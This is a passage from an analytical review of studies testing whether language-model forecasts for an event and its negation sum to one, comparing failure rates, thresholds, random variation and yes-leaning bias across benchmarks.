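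The threshold for the frequentist metric is the error that a forecaster who simulated the world 400 times would stay within 99% of the time. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 59% for its negation score 0.128 and pass, because the limit is 0.129. The researchers chose this threshold to match the first metric's, so similar failure rates on the two metrics are not independent confirmation.

The paper includes negation results for three of the models, and results for the others are in its released data. The table also shows results for paraphrases, where the model answers two differently worded versions of the same question.

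| Forecaster | Questions | Negation: pairs failing | Negation: mean V | Paraphrase: pairs failing | Paraphrase: mean V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | Forecasting platforms | 58% | 0.07 | 56% | 0.07 |
| o1-mini | News | 52% | 0.08 | 53% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | News | 43% | 0.036 | 27% | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 2028 | 49% | 0.033 | 37% | 0.014 |

On the frequentist metric, o1-mini failed 61% of the platform pairs and 56% of the news pairs. This difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is about seven points for a rate of 58% with 200 pairs, and about six points for a rate of 52% with 300 pairs.

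o1-mini gave inconsistent answers to two wordings of the same question about as often as to a question and its negation. Most of its failures on negation therefore probably have little to do with negation and would appear whenever it answers a question twice. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o failed clearly more often on negations than on paraphrases, and their mean V was more than twice as large on negations, so for these models the negated form seems to add inconsistency. Asking the identical question twice would have been a useful control, because it would show how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Paleka and colleagues leave estimating this variation to future work.

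GPT-4o-mini was also more consistent than o1-mini on the news questions, even though o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of its day. A faulty instruction may have contributed to this. The prompt that asks for reasoning first, which both o1-mini and this version of GPT-4o received, tells the model to give a small probability when NO is unlikely. A model that followed this instruction would lower its forecast for the more likely outcome in each pair and leave the other unchanged, which would push the sum below one. It is hard to say whether this happened often.

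The mean V limits how large the gaps can be. V is never smaller than the squared gap, so the negation squared error is at most the mean V. The root-mean-square gap, a measure of the typical gap that gives extra weight to large ones, is therefore at most the square root of the mean V. This limit is about 26 points for o1-mini on the platform questions and 28 on the news questions, and about 19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18 for GPT-4o. The true figures are lower to the extent that the models gave forecasts near 0 or 100%.

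### Separate chats and a single conversation

In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can update probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Before that, they had to establish that the stated numbers behave like probabilities at all. They checked three rules:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
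- Monotonicity: an event should be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. Nvidia's share price is at least as likely to close below $150 as below $140.
- Normalization: an event and its complement should have probabilities that sum to one.

Only normalization concerns complement pairs, and the researchers tested it on ten pairs. They took the original questions from the June 21, 2026 release of ForecastBench and wrote the negations themselves, staying close to the original style. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B both versions. Only Qwen answers without reasoning first. The prompt described the model as an expert predictor of future events, gave the question without resolution criteria, and asked for a single decimal number.

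When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. With ten pairs, these rates are very imprecise. For example, five failures out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true rate.

The researchers published some of the failures. These are the complement pairs among them.

| Model | Event | Forecast for the event | Forecast for the negation | Gap |
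| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 1, 2026 | 35% | 88% | +23 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | The same | 15% | 80% | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | The same | 20% | 90% | +10 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 60% | 50% | +10 points |

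(The paper lists the last pair under monotonicity, apparently by mistake.) In the most striking example, Gemini put the chance of a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan at 35% when asked directly, but its answer to the negation implies 12%. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so we can't infer much from them about the usual size of the gap.

Two of the ten pairs are not true complements. One asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and its negation asks whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned voluntarily, a strict reader would answer NO to both, so correct forecasts could sum to less than one. The other pair asks whether the Cuban government will lose power before 2027 and whether it will still hold power on January 1. If the government fell and then returned to power, both answers would be YES.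 These cases are unlikely, but Filbry and colleagues count any deviation from one as a violation, so a model that gave them even a 1% chance would be counted as inconsistent.

They defend this strict standard by arguing that raising the stakes can make any sure loss as large as one likes. That is correct for bets at fixed prices, but the standard makes the failure rate hard to interpret when a system's answers vary randomly. Suppose a model gives the right probability plus a random error of −1, 0 or +1 point, each equally likely. It would fail two-thirds of all complement pairs under this standard, although its largest gap would be two points.

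In the second half of the experiment, the researchers asked each model the related questions one after another in the same chat, with its earlier answers still visible. Across all three rules, failures fell to 3 of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and 1 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules, but fail across separate chats because the chats share no lasting representation.

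This seems right, and it also explains why someone who informally tests a chatbot by asking both versions in one conversation may find nothing wrong. But probabilities that sum to one within a chat are not necessarily a better forecast. If Gemini has just given 35% for Taiwan, it can subtract and answer the negation with 65%. If the negation had come first and received 88%, subtraction would give 12% for the event. The probabilities would sum to one in both conversations, but the two forecasts for the event would differ by 23 points.

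Filbry and colleagues also cite several other recent coherence audits, including Li and Sreedhar's *Outcome-free arbitrage audits and coherence repairs for LLM forecasters*, from a 2026 workshop on AI forecasting.

### GPT-5.1 with web search

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported the largest set of complement pairs among these studies, nearly 1,600 from ForecastBench. They mainly aimed to repair inconsistent forecasts, but they first measured the unrepaired forecasts of GPT-5.1 with web search. They report the negation squared error, whose square root, the typical gap, is easier to interpret.

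| Questions | Negation squared error | Typical gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 0.0773 | 28 points |
| Dataset | 0.0164 | 13 points |
| Average of the two, equally weighted | 0.0468 | 22 points |

The main figure depends on the weighting. If every question counted equally, the dataset questions would have the most influence on the result because there are so many of them, and the typical gap would be about 16 points.

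The paper does not explain why market questions have much larger gaps. One plausible reason is that a dataset question usually concerns a regularly published number, such as a count of riots compared with its past average. The same figures are relevant to the question and its negation, so both versions lead to similar estimates of the event's probability. A market question may concern a one-off political event, and two searches about it can find articles that support different outcomes.

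A typical gap of 28 points could come from occasional large errors rather than from most pairs being off by about that much, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. If the model gave 95% to an event and then, misreading the negation as the original question, gave 95% again, the squared gap would be 0.81. Mistakes like this in fewer than one in ten market pairs would account for the entire mean squared gap of 0.0773, even if every other pair summed exactly to one. Yuan and colleagues do not report the distribution of gaps, which would show whether a few large errors or many moderate ones produced the figure.

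They do provide a way to separate random variation from lasting disagreement. In a comparison test, they ran the forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers, and the negation squared error fell from 0.0468 to 0.0112. If the runs are independent, the error is the sum of a persistent part B and a random part R, and averaging ten runs divides only R by ten:

B + R = 0.0468

B + R/10 = 0.0112

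Solving these gives R ≈ 0.0396 and B ≈ 0.0072, so about 85% of the negation squared error was random variation between runs, including any caused by searches returning different articles. The persistent gap is typically about 8 points.

The 22-point figure is still the relevant one for someone who asks GPT-5.1 a question once, because a single answer contains all of the random variation. The 8-point figure is much more relevant to whether the model has a stable tendency to treat an event and its negation inconsistently, and it suggests a fairly modest effect.

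The same calculation helps with a weakness in the audit of the negations. The researchers read 50 approved negations and found no faults, but they drew the sample at random, and about 85% of the test questions are dataset questions. A random sample of 50 would contain only about eight market negations. Finding no faults in eight is compatible with a fault rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence, so the audit says little about the very questions on which the gaps are largest. (Negations do seem to be the easy case. The judge model rejected only one of them, but 35 of 404 attempts to divide an event's possible outcomes into several exclusive questions.)

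A faulty negation, however, would cause a similar gap on every run, so its effect would be part of B, the persistent part. Even if all of B came from market questions, it would be at most 0.0144 there, because the overall figure is the average of the two groups. That is less than a fifth of the 0.0773 measured on market questions. Faulty pairs may account for some of the persistent gap, but they cannot be the main reason GPT-5.1's forecasts fail to sum to one.

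### Why the failure rates do not form a trend

Comparing the percentages by date can't show whether models are improving, because the rates depend on the threshold at least as much as on the model. The rates were 58% and 52% for o1-mini in 2024, and more than half for most of Filbry and colleagues' tests in 2026.

Suppose a model answers in whole percentages, all fairly close to 50%, and its gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 22 points. It would fail about 98% of pairs if any deviation counts as a failure, as in Filbry and colleagues' test. It would fail about 65% at a threshold of 10 points, roughly Paleka and colleagues' standard for forecasts in this range, and about 36% at a threshold of 20 points.

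Even with the same threshold, the arbitrage metric can mislead about progress because it penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 100%. If a newer model has more knowledge and so gives more extreme forecasts, its failure rate could rise even as its gaps in percentage points shrink.

The results can at least be compared using squared gaps. GPT-5.1's typical gap on market questions in 2026 was 28 points, compared with at most about 26 points for o1-mini on Metaculus and Manifold questions in 2024. This is some evidence that gaps don't disappear on their own as forecasters become more accurate. It does not show that GPT-5.1 is less consistent than o1-mini, because GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question, which can add disagreement, and the two systems answered different questions with negations written by different models.

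Measuring a trend across generations of models would require giving them the same pairs, with the same prompt and the same access to search, and running each question several times. Paleka and colleagues drew the pairs for their eight models from a common pool, so their released data can be used to compare systems from 2024. None of the more recent studies covers enough models to extend that comparison. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, a year before Yuan and colleagues published their results, so its gaps may not be typical of newer systems.

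## Tests on events whose logical relations are exact

Some models' forecasts for an event and its negation come very close to summing to one when the negation is exact by definition and the prompt supplies all the data. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had average gaps of at most 0.4 percentage points on questions about the next day's share price, compared with a persistent gap of about 8 points for GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench questions. Other models did much worse with equally exact negations, so an exact negation is not enough to make forecasts sum to one.

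These tests remove most of the doubt about whether the two events in a pair are exact negations. It is clear whether a number falls below −1, while deciding whether an action counts as a blockade can take judgment. Most of the tests also give the model the same evidence when asking about an event and when asking about its negation. In some of them, the researchers can compute the correct probability.

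A drawback of these tests is that they differ from ordinary forecasting. If a model's answers about share prices match, it may only have done the same calculation twice. Forecasting whether a government will fall requires judging which evidence matters, and that judgment can differ between sessions.

### Fourteen events about one day's return

Andrews and Sarkar built their test from stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. All the dates fall after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, so that model's training data cannot include the outcomes. The prompt lists the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and leaves out the company's name. The next day's return on the same scale, z, falls in exactly one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1.

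Four bins combine into 16 events. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14, which form seven complement pairs, such as "z falls below −1" and "z does not fall below −1". The researchers asked each question in a fresh session and requested a probability to four decimal places.

They used a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear limits, to calculate the largest sure profit across all 14 forecasts. It finds the bets within the one-unit limit on stakes that maximise the bettor's smallest profit across the four bins.

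In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 to the bin from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 to the bin from 0 to 1, which add to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two bins combined. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each bin and sells a third of a ticket on the combination earns about 0.011 whatever the value of z.

That bet involves no complement pair. The measure pools complements with every other relation among the 14 events, and Andrews and Sarkar do not report the complement gaps separately. But a bet on a single complement pair is always available to the program and would earn half that pair's gap, so no gap can be more than twice the reported profit.

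| Model and question | Mean sure profit per unit staked | Ceiling on the average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, next day | 0.0021 | 0.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one day two years ahead | 0.0080 | 1.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one day ten years ahead | 0.0077 | 1.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2, next day | 0.1994 | 40 points |

GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 3.2 had the lowest and highest profits of the 15 models, which also included several versions of Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini. The range is wide, about a hundredfold, and it is mostly not sampling error: 101 of the 105 possible comparisons between two models showed a clear difference. (The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.)

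For GPT-OSS-120B, the ceiling is low enough to be informative. The profit was below 0.01 on 94 of the 100 stock-days, so the average gap on those days was under 2 points. Mistral Small's ceiling is too high to be very informative. If a model gave each of the four bins 45% and each bin's negation 55%, every complement pair would sum to exactly one, but the bins would sum to 180%, and a bettor could earn 0.20 per unit by selling all four. The profit against Mistral Small was almost exactly that, so its complement gaps could be anywhere from zero to 40 points.

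GPT-OSS-120B is also atypical. The researchers chose it for their detailed experiments partly because early trials on other data suggested it was particularly coherent.

### Asking related questions together

Andrews and Sarkar next asked GPT-OSS-120B several questions in one prompt. Pairing each event with its complement lowered the average profit, but pairing events with no such close logical relation raised it. Asking two questions at once therefore does not alone explain the improvement.

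Complement pairing did not remove all of the profit, probably because it leaves the other relations unchecked. A model given "below −1" and "not below −1" together can make their probabilities add to one, but the prompt does not include its answers for the other three bins. When the researchers listed all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about the size that rounding would produce.

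This agrees with Filbry and colleagues' finding that failures mostly disappeared when models answered related questions in one conversation. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently apply the rules when it is given all the events together. But Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that people rarely list every related event when they ask for a forecast. Results from the full panel don't show that forecasts requested in the usual way are any more consistent.

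Linking events across stocks and across days raised the profit. For two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised it by about 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit itself. Most of the added difficulty concerns conjunctions, such as both stocks falling, so we learn little about negation from it.

### Irrelevant remarks and useful information

In another experiment, the researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. The seven notes included ones about having had coffee that morning, being scared of what the stock might do, and having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes raised the profit, and the largest increases came from an optimistic note and one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

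The worst notes raised the profit roughly tenfold, but only to about 0.02. At that level, the average complement gap is at most about 4 points.

A simple model shows how a stray 70% could make forecasts incoherent. Suppose it pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. If t is the forecast without the note, the new forecasts for an event and its negation are

0.9t + 0.07 and 0.9(1 − t) + 0.07

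which sum to 1.04. The four separate bins sum to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor can earn 0.04/2 = 0.020 per unit from the complement pair or 0.18/4 = 0.045 from the bins, so the linear program would bet on the bins. In this example the true complement gap is 4 points, while doubling the profit gives a ceiling of 9.

Some of the notes are slightly relevant, since a person who is optimistic about a stock might have a reason. But a reason to expect a rise is also a reason to doubt a fall, so it should change both forecasts and leave them consistent with each other.

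Relevant information had mixed effects. Adding a count of how often each bin had occurred in the previous 60 days lowered the profit. Telling the model to count for itself and then apply its judgement raised it considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it much more. The headline result is probably the most relevant to ordinary forecasting, because forecasters who search for information read news.

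GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistencies were very small but mostly persistent, with little due to random variation. The model gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, and averaging the passes reduced the profit only modestly. For GPT-5.1 with web search, by contrast, random variation accounted for about 85% of the negation squared error.

### Reasoning from supplied records

In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on invented records. One item is about whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, each either careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time). The prompt gives each source's past record and the overall share of careful sources, 65%, but doesn't identify which ones are careful.

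Potash asked for the probability that the plant closes, the probability that one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. Every question went to the model in a separate call. The answers should obey the law of total probability, which here gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and if it is careful, the plant closes with probability 0.114. The newspaper is careless with probability 0.742, and if it is careless, the plant closes with probability 0.374. Together these imply that the plant closes with probability 0.307, which should match the direct answer about the plant.

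Potash also checked directly whether P(X) and P(not-X) sum to one, and whether the probabilities of the unstated variable's possible values, such as careful and careless, sum to one. Potash reports only combined results for these two checks, with a median deviation from one that ranged from 0 to 2 points.

Most checks of the second kind also, in effect, concern complement pairs. In 105 of the 130 cases with an unstated variable, the variable has only two possible values, and the prompt makes clear that exactly one of them applies. The other 25 involve three possible faults in a machine. Across the 130 cases alone, the medians again ran from 0 to 2 points. The pooled figure is therefore fairly safe to read as a result about complements.

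| Model | Sums to one: median deviation | Total probability: median mismatch | Total probability: mean mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 points | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

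Potash concludes that models pass simple checks almost everywhere and fail specifically when they have to reason through an unstated variable. The table supports this for Haiku and Grok. For GLM and Gemini, the contrast is weaker than Potash's conclusion suggests, because it comes partly from comparing a median with a mean. GLM's two medians, for example, are 2.0 and 2.4 points.

A model could also miss badly on 40% of complement pairs and still have a median of zero. Some of Claude Opus's sums must have been far from one, because rescaling them to one reduced its average mismatch by about a quarter. But most of the mismatch remained after rescaling in every model, so the difficulty goes beyond making two probabilities add up to one.

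That difficulty depended on how much the prompt specified. All seven models were nearly consistent on invented items that stated every probability and didn't combine several claims. The worst results came from items that combined several claims and described the sources only in words, such as "almost always correct". Haiku's average mismatch on these was 0.80 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between 50% and about 69%.

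### Exact negations that still leave large gaps

Results are very different for pairs of statements without supplied records. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 uncertain claims, mostly scientific and historical, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

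They tested six models on 400 of the pairs and GPT-4o on 100. When they asked directly for probabilities, the sum differed from 100% by more than 10 percentage points for 72% of pairs on average. This rate ranged from 53% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Asking the models to think step by step barely changed the average, which was 73%.

GPT-4o's probabilities for an event and its negation missed a sum of 100% by more than 10 points on 59% of these pairs, give or take about ten points because the sample was small. Random variation and faulty negations are both unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers averaged five answers to each question and people had checked the negations. Paleka and colleagues found a failure rate of 49% for GPT-4o on their 2028 questions, with a threshold of about 10 points for forecasts near 50%. The failure rate was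 no lower with hand-checked negations, which makes it less likely that bad pairs caused most of the failures Paleka and colleagues found.

The claims have a different weakness. A model might give low probabilities to both the claim that left-handed people score "slightly" higher and its negation, because neither seems a fair summary of the research. The prompt asked how confident the model was that the statement was "correct, accurate, and truthful", which may encourage such answers. Five of the seven models were also small, and researchers compressed them further to save computing power.

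Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, avoided vague claims by putting the definitions into the question. They gave models either a pair of sentences or a medical research question with passages from a study, listed three possible labels, and stated in each prompt that exactly one applied. The models then answered questions such as "Is it true that the label is not entailment?", where entailment means that the first sentence guarantees the second.

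The researchers compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Across 480 complement pairs, Jev's average absolute gap was 6.4 points. Qwen's was 12.2 points when it stated its probabilities and 29.3 points when the researchers calculated them from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". The second method more than doubled the gap for the same model and questions, so a gap measured with one method may reflect the method as much as the model.

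A few large errors may account for most of Qwen's average gap of 12.2 points, as with GPT-5.1 on market questions. Qwen put both members of a pair on the same side of 50% in 57 of 480 cases. But 70% of its answers were 95% or 5%, and giving 95% to both members of a pair produces a gap of 90 points. If all 57 pairs had gaps of about that size, they would contribute 10.7 of the 12.2 points.

By contrast, Jev's average gap was about 14 points when it gave the original statement a probability between 30% and 70%, and about 2 points when that probability was at most 10% or at least 90%. Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev did not improve when Li and colleagues sent all the related questions together. Jev presumably answers each question without using the others, though its design is not public.

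Probabilities for a statement and its exact negation need not sum to one when a model is asked whether each follows from a set of premises. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models a set of premises and asked about a conclusion and its negation, using a theorem prover to verify that the negation was exact. The average sum of the two probabilities ranged from 0.115 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.698 for TinyLlama. But the premises often settle neither statement. If the question is whether each statement follows from them, "no" is then the right answer both times, and a sum well below one is not an error. Only sums above one are contradictions, and TinyLlama's exceeded one on every example.

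Larger and newer models can do far better on this kind of test. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5 followed almost perfectly the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one. The task came from a large study of human judgement in which people made several kinds of probability error.

### Other probability rules and what they imply for complements

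In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold. The models' sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. The study did not report whether P(A) and P(not-A) summed to one.

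Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory from psychology, the Bayesian sampler. A person, or a model, imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and then pulls the result towards 50%. The strength of the pull depends on a number β. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. In the rain example, two of the three answers are added and one is subtracted, so the combination averages 0.1 instead of zero. But for a complement pair, the pull towards 50% works like hedging and cancels out on average. The theory therefore predicts incoherent judgements that would not show up in the average complement gap.

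The CoherenceBench tests have no complement check either. The nearest equivalent is a test in which Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen model answer each factual question 16 times and state how likely each answer was to be right. They added the probabilities of the different answers, at most one of which can be correct. The totals differed from one by 5.06 on average, so they typically came to about six.

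This is a serious failure, but the model never assessed the negation of an answer. It mostly gave the answer it had just produced a probability close to one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute such overconfidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim when the model knows little about it. They found more suggestibility on claims that models were less accurate about. If the same tendency affects forecasts, a model that knows little about an event might accept both the event and its negation, giving them probabilities that sum to more than one.

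### Why share prices and news questions give different gaps

One likely reason is that both versions of the question rely on the same figures, as was suggested for GPT-5.1's smaller gaps on dataset questions. A model can count the same 60 numbers to forecast either a return below −1 or a return not below −1.

Several other results fit this explanation. Potash's models were most consistent when the prompt stated every probability. Freedman and Toni's claims came with no data, and their gaps were large even after averaging. A headline made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, though its gaps remained small.

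Telling GPT-OSS-120B to count the returns made its results worse, although it should have helped if a shared calculation were all that mattered. The model may have miscounted, or the instruction to apply judgement afterwards may have led to a different adjustment in each session.

GPT-5.1's separate web searches probably add to the difference, since the stock prompt never changed. The searches could explain much of the random variation in its forecasts, but they are a weaker explanation for the 8 points that remained after ten runs.

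The choice of model also matters, but it is hard to say how much because none of these studies gave the same model both kinds of question. GPT-OSS-120B might have large gaps on political events, and GPT-5.1 might have almost none on stock returns. Giving GPT-5.1 one fixed set of articles for both versions of each ForecastBench question would at least separate the effect of searching from the effect of judging the same evidence twice.

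## Does the wording push the answer?

In GPT-5.1's forecasts, the wording seems to add more noise than bias. Random variation between runs accounts for about 85% of the negation squared error, and a general lean towards YES explains only a small part of the rest. Many other models lean more clearly, usually towards YES. In the largest test that records the direction, the probabilities of an outcome and its negation added up to between 104% and 117% on average for 14 of 16 models.

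### Negated questions produce noisier forecasts

Of GPT-5.1's negation squared error of 0.0468, about 0.0396 is random variation between runs, and the remaining 0.007 or so is persistent. Yuan and colleagues do not report the variation separately for the original and negated questions, but it follows from their accuracy figures. Random variation raises the expected Brier score by an amount equal to its variance, and averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of that. On the original questions, averaging lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. The variance there is therefore

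0.00996 / 0.9 ≈ 0.011

The noise in the gap is the sum of the variances on the two questions, so the negated questions account for the remainder:

0.0396 − 0.0111 ≈ 0.029

The forecast for an original question typically varies by about 11 percentage points from run to run, and the forecast for its negation by about 17. These estimates are rough because a few large errors on market questions could change them a lot. Still, most of the noise seems to come from the negated questions.

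### Why the negated forecasts are less accurate

GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.1765 against 0.1517 on the originals. Both sets cover the same events and resolution dates, so the underlying events are equally hard to predict. The extra noise accounts for about 70% of the difference in scores (0.0175 of 0.0248).

The noise could come from the model occasionally missing the negation and answering the original question instead. If every event had a probability of either 10% or 90%, each such mistake would move the forecast by 80 percentage points. A model that made this mistake on about 3% of its runs would produce all of the extra variance. Its Brier score on negated questions would also rise by about 0.018, close to the amount that the noise explains.

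Web search could also explain the gaps. News reports usually describe what might happen, and a search for a company "failing to" launch a product may return a more haphazard set of articles than a search for the launch. The negations also have criteria that a machine wrote by reversing someone else's, which probably makes them harder to follow. Misreading these criteria would produce rare but very large gaps, while erratic searches would produce many moderate ones, so the distribution of gaps would help separate the two explanations.

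A uniform lean towards YES or NO is a weak explanation for the lower accuracy. GPT-5.1's average lean is only about 1.4 points per forecast (calculated below). A lean that small would produce the whole difference in accuracy only if, without it, the model's forecasts for the original events were 43 points too low on average.

### The direction each cause predicts

Each possible cause of a persistent gap predicts a sign, which an unsigned measure such as the negation squared error cannot show.

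| Possible cause | Effect on the two forecasts | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with whatever the question states | Both rise | Positive |
| Looking mainly for evidence of the stated outcome | Both rise | Positive |
| Overlooking "not" | The forecast for not-P moves to the forecast for P | Positive for likely events, negative for unlikely ones |
| Answering NO out of habit | Both fall | Negative |
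| Expecting things to stay as they are | The forecast for a change falls, and the forecast for no change rises | Zero |
| Optimism | The forecast for the good outcome rises, and the forecast for the bad one falls | Zero |

The last two can make forecasts badly wrong, but they are assumptions about the world rather than reactions to the wording. If such an assumption is consistent, it will affect the answers to both questions.

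### GPT-5.1's average gap

One of Yuan and colleagues' comparison tests indirectly shows whether GPT-5.1's average gap is positive or negative. They multiplied every forecast by 1 − λ to see whether shrinking alone would improve the forecasts. Shrinking reduces the squared gap more when the two forecasts in a pair tend to add to more than one.

The first step is to find λ. The monotonicity violation, the amount by which a narrower event's forecast exceeds that of a broader one, shrinks in proportion to the forecasts. It fell by 4.94%, so λ is 0.0494. Shrinking changes the gap from g to

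(1 − λ)(1 + g) − 1 = (1 − λ)g − λ

Squaring this and averaging over the pairs gives

new squared error = (1 − λ)² × old squared error − 2λ(1 − λ) × average gap + λ²

The squared error fell from 0.04683 to 0.04205, so

0.04205 = 0.04231 − 0.0940 × average gap + 0.00245

and the average gap is about +0.029. GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its negation thus added to about 103% on average, give or take 2 points or so.

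This is a small lean towards YES. The square of the average gap is 0.0008, which is about 12% of the persistent squared error and less than 2% of the total. Most of the persistent gap must therefore vary from question to question, with some pairs summing to more than one and others to less than one. Subtracting a constant from every forecast would correct very little of it.

### Sixteen models on reversed scenarios

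*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measures the sign directly, using 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, public policy and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not. The model answers each question at least five times, which averages out most of the random variation.

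| Model | Average gap |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

The table shows seven of the 16 models, including the two extremes. The two Claude models were the only ones with negative gaps. The results were similar in six languages and depended much more on the model than on the language.

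GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly consistent on questions about the next day's share prices, with average gaps of at most 0.4 points. It was less consistent on everyday scenarios, even though "passes" and "does not pass" are clearly complements, probably because those scenarios gave it too little data. On 15 control items that stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, or required only a simple calculation, the models' average gap was zero.

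Cho and Koshiyama call a positive gap optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. This seems mistaken to me, because the gap stays the same if the good and bad outcomes are swapped. Suppose the true chance of passing is 60%. A model that gives 80% for passing and 20% for not passing is optimistic, yet its gap is zero. A model that gives 60% and 50% has a gap of +10 and counts as optimistic, although it only overestimates the chance of not passing.

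They also split each gap by measuring how far the average answer to each kind of question was from 50%. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 4.2 points above 50% for good outcomes and 5.5 points above for bad ones. Sonnet's averaged 6.6 points below for good outcomes and 1.1 points below for bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks. This assumes that good outcomes happen half the time, but the scenarios are invented and have no correct answer. If the right average for good outcomes were 45%, Sonnet would be nearly accurate about those and would underestimate the risks.

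Most of the models in this experiment give an event and its negation probabilities that sum to more than one. The experiment can't show whether the excess comes from good outcomes or from negated sentences, because the bad outcome in the examples is usually the one with "not" in it. A better design would include scenarios in which the negated outcome is the good one, such as a patient not falling ill. Cho and Koshiyama also reviewed scenarios for uneven wording when the total was off by more than 20 points on average, which may have removed some of the largest gaps.

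### Agreeing with whatever the question states

People in surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a bias known as acquiescence. A similar bias in a language model would raise the probabilities it gives to both an event and its negation.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for this in forecasting. The researchers collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The average forecast was 57% and the median 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved YES. The researchers suggest that acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of the question, may explain the gap.

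A surplus of YES forecasts does not by itself show that wording affects the forecasts. Suppose a model's forecasts average 57% when 45% of the events happen. The model might add 12 points to the probability of whatever it is asked about. It would then give the negations an average of 67% instead of the correct 55%, for an average gap of +24 points. Or it might overestimate how often such events happen, however the question is worded. It would then give the negations an average of 43%, and the average gap would be zero. The forecasts for the original questions are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the negated questions too, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not do.

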